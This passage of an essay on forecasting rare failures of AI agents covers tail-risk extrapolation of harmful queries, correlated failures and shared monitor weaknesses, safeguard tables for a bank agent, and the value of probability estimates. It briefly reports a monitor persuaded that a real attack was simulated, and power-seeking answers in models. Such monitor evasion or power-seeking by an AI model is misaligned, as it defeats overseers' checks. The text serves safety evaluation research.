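To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000. In most of these tests, $p$ was the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence. This probability takes little compute to calculate, but it leaves out every other harmful answer.

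The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Overestimates are usually safer, since an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, but the average error was under two percentage points because most of the probabilities were very small. Nearly three quarters of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the others must have missed by factors in the thousands on average. A developer should therefore put little weight on a single forecast, especially one based on 100 queries, as these were the least accurate.

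In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues collected at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and counted those containing a key piece of harmful information. They correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would elicit such information more than half the time. They also gave models harmless-looking instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and forecast how likely the models were to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions. A model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does as an agent, as with Mythos 5.

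The tests used Claude 3 and 3.5 models from 2024, so they provide little direct evidence about agents that work for hours. The forecasts covered at most about 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation sets, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion would extrapolate by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to larger deployments, but checking this would require millions to billions of queries.

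Follow-up work has mostly tried to make the estimates with less computation or more precision. If a query has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, testers need about 30,000 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a more efficient way to estimate such probabilities and uses them to forecast the risk from new queries. Its test used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries, and 30% of the paraphrases were used to make the forecast and 70% to check it. The second set was only a little over twice as large as the first, and a random split probably put versions of the same query in both, so the task was much easier than forecasting the risk for a set a thousand times as large.

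*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers precise estimates for individual events, which could replace some of the rough inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. Searching for prompts that cause severe failures doesn't show how likely those failures are, so *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability of failure under a stated distribution of prompts. Customers' prompts may not follow that distribution.

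Testers can also oversample dangerous conversations and correct for it afterwards, which Williams and colleagues suggest for future versions of their simulation. Suppose one bank conversation in 1,000 involves changing both a phone number and an address, and the agent fails in one in 10,000 of these. If it never fails in other conversations, its overall failure rate is one in ten million. In 100,000 ordinary conversations, testers would have about a 1% chance of seeing a failure. In 100,000 trials of the dangerous kind, they would expect ten failures, and could divide the measured rate by 1,000 to get the overall rate. But they need to know which conversations are dangerous. If the agent also fails in kinds of conversation they didn't test, their estimate will be too low.

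### Where extrapolation fails

A forecast can fail even when the conversations in use come from the same distribution as those in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) considers a mixture in which a small share $\epsilon$ of cases behaves differently from the rest. With $m$ test cases and $N$ cases in use, the chance that the rare kind is absent from the test but appears in use is

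$$(1-\epsilon)^m\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^N\right]$$

Suppose that in one conversation in 100,000, a database error shows the agent another customer's record. With 1,000 test conversations and a million real ones, the error has a 99% chance of appearing only after release. In that case, a trend line fitted to the test results describes only how the agent behaves with correct records, so a forecast based on it could look accurate and still miss this failure.

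Changes in what people ask for cause a similar problem. Suppose the bank lets the agent close accounts, and one conversation in 10,000 involves a closure. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of these, closures add one failure per million conversations, ten times the old rate of one in ten million. Williams and colleagues warn that even oversampling won't help if old conversations don't lead the model to use its new abilities.

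Attackers also learn from each other, whereas Jones and colleagues assume that each query is an independent draw from a fixed distribution. In the worked example, the worst of 10,000 queries had a 10% chance of causing a failure. If one customer sends that query once, the bank can expect 0.1 failures on average. If a fraudster posts it online and others send it 1,000 times, the bank can expect 100 failures from the same model.

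Many copies of a system can also fail at once. Suppose 10,000 businesses use the same agent, and each copy has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one copy will fail each day. If they all have the same cause, such as a faulty update, every copy may fail on the same day about once in 27 years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but 10,000 failures on one day could be a disaster that no single business can handle.

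Independent failures would show up quickly in 100 days of testing, with about 100 cases, but the shared failure would have only a 1% chance of appearing. If no failure appears, the upper bound on the probability of a shared failure is 3% per day, because a cause that affects every copy at once has had only 100 trials. Counting each copy on each day as a separate trial gives a million trials and a bound of 3 per million, but that calculation is valid only for independent failures.

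Safeguards can have the same weakness as the agent they check. If an agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 conversations and a checker misses one error in 1,000, multiplying the two rates gives one undetected error per million conversations. But if the checker misses 10% of the agent's errors because it shares the agent's weakness, about 100 per million conversations will go undetected. One of Anthropic's monitors failed in this way when it accepted a model's reasoning that a real attack was simulated.

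Butler and Finelli examined the assumption of independent failures in aircraft software. One proposed safeguard was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use whichever output most versions agreed on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs each and found that they failed together much more often than independence would predict, probably because the teams had found some of the same cases difficult.

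A long test may not reveal such a dependence. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. There is about a 92% chance that 100 years of testing will produce no joint failure. An engineer who then assumes independence will underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

Some harms have no near misses to extrapolate from. The bank can count how often the agent starts to change an address for an impostor and then stops. It has no similar count for a rumour about the agent that makes thousands of customers withdraw their money in an afternoon, because that harm depends on how customers react to each other. Better estimates of what the model writes wouldn't help much in predicting it.

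### What scenarios can still do

The probability of a rare event can sometimes be calculated. Goodwin and Wright, in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, give the example of the UK lottery, where any particular set of numbers had a one-in-13,983,816 chance of winning. We can work this out from the rules of the draw, even if that set has never won. A financial crash or a new kind of AI failure is harder to predict because nobody knows the rules that produce it.

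In their 2010 review, Goodwin and Wright identify six causes of poor forecasts. There may be too few comparable past events, or the past events may be out of date or contain no extremes. Forecasters may also choose the wrong statistical model, misunderstand what causes what, rely on misleading mental shortcuts, or frame the question too narrowly. Their example of a wrong model is the normal distribution, which many financial models used. Under that distribution, the stock market crash of 1987, a fall of 20 standard deviations, should practically never have happened.

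Extreme value theory avoids fitting the tail to ordinary days, but Goodwin and Wright point out that it still depends on a few extreme observations. Including more observations makes the estimate steadier, but the added ones are less extreme and may bias it. Jones and colleagues face the same trade-off in choosing the top ten scores.

Goodwin and Wright also reviewed expert judgement, prediction markets and several other methods, and found fundamental weaknesses in all of them. Scenario planning can help people imagine events that have not happened before, because they work through how causes interact. But the planners may start from current conditions and whatever is in the news, and they can only connect events through causes they believe in. Vivid detail can also make them too confident in a story, and group discussion may strengthen the assumptions they already share.

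A scenario team can miss the same failure as a test suite. Managers who have spent a year worrying about fraud will write scenarios about fraud and ask the testers to check for it. If neither group thinks of a database error that shows the agent another customer's record, agreement between the scenarios and the tests is no evidence that the error can't happen. Goodwin and Wright recommend challenging the group's thinking, for example by appointing a devil's advocate or bringing in outsiders. This makes omissions less likely, but nobody can check a list of scenarios against everything that might happen.

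Scenarios are still useful for finding mechanisms that testers can then try out. They are also good for checking whether one cause would defeat several safeguards. The bank's planners could list its safeguards and ask what each cause would do to them:

| Cause | Agent's security question | AI monitor | Alert to customer's phone | Staff approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thief hijacks the phone number | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
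| Supplier replaces the model behind both agent and monitor | May fail | May fail | Works | Works |
| Thieves steal customer records with security answers | Fails | Fails | Works | Fails |
| December rush | Works | Works | Customers can't reach anyone | Staff hurry |

A thief with the stolen records gets past three of the four safeguards, because the thief's answers look correct to the agent, the monitor and the staff. If each safeguard normally failed to stop one attack in ten, multiplying the rates would suggest that one attack in 10,000 succeeds. But if 1% of attacks used stolen records and the phone alert missed a tenth of those, at least one attack in 1,000 would succeed. The planners can see the problem without these numbers, and they could respond by requiring something a thief can't copy from a database.

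Goodwin and Wright also recommend protecting the organisation against harmful events without having to forecast them. The bank could limit the agent to sending 50 cards a day to new addresses, with staff handling the rest. This would cap one kind of loss, whether the cause was a fraud ring, a bad model update or something missing from every scenario. The bank could also practise switching the agent off and contacting affected customers. It would need separate limits for other kinds of harm, since a cap on cards would not stop the agent from revealing account details.

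### Whether to give such events a probability

People disagree about whether to assign a probability to a disaster that has never happened. One argument for doing so is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a safeguard costs the bank $200,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $500 million. It pays for itself on average if the yearly chance of the loss is above

$$\frac{200{,}000}{500{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{2{,}500}$$

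A manager who rejects the safeguard to save money is acting as if the chance is lower, even if nobody writes down an estimate. Writing down the estimate lets colleagues ask where it came from.

Goodwin and Wright agree that a reliable probability is useful even when very low, for example when deciding how much to spend on earthquake preparation. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that quantifying software reliability helps show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, though he doubts it will always be practical. Stating probabilities also removes the reward for always predicting disaster. TerraDaily's *Evaluating forecasts of extreme events* explains that scoring methods can assess probability distributions while giving extra weight to extreme outcomes.

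The main argument against such estimates is that nobody gets enough feedback to improve them. Goodwin and Wright point out that weather forecasters have plenty of data and see results quickly, while someone estimating the risk of a major nuclear accident may get no feedback at all. Suppose one adviser gives the bank's disaster a 0.1% chance per year and another gives it 1%. After ten years without a disaster, the evidence favours the first adviser by a factor of only 1.09. It would take about 330 such years to favour the first by 20 to 1, far longer than the bank would keep using the same agent.

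A very low number can also hide doubt about the reasoning behind it. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider what to conclude when an expert is less than certain of a claim about reliability. If the expert has confidence $1-x$ that the failure probability is at most $y$, the highest overall probability of failure consistent with this is

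$$x+y-xy$$

If an expert is 99% sure that the probability of failure is at most one in a million, the worst-case probability of failure is just over 1%, and almost all of that comes from the 1% doubt. This worst case assumes that the system always fails if the expert is wrong, which one successful test would rule out. Still, lowering the claimed limit $y$ from one in a million to one in a billion would hardly change the result unless the expert also became more confident.

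Probabilities are easier to defend when people give them as ranges and compare those ranges with the probability that would justify acting. Makridakis and Bakas, in *Forecasting and uncertainty*, similarly recommend aiming for a realistic assessment of uncertainty instead of an accurate forecast. If the bank's advisers put the yearly chance of the loss anywhere from one in 100,000 to one in 100, their estimates are too far apart to show whether the $200,000 safeguard is worth buying. But a safeguard that prevents the same loss for $2,000 a year is worth buying at any chance above one in 250,000, so all the advisers should support it, even though their estimates differ by up to a factor of 1,000.
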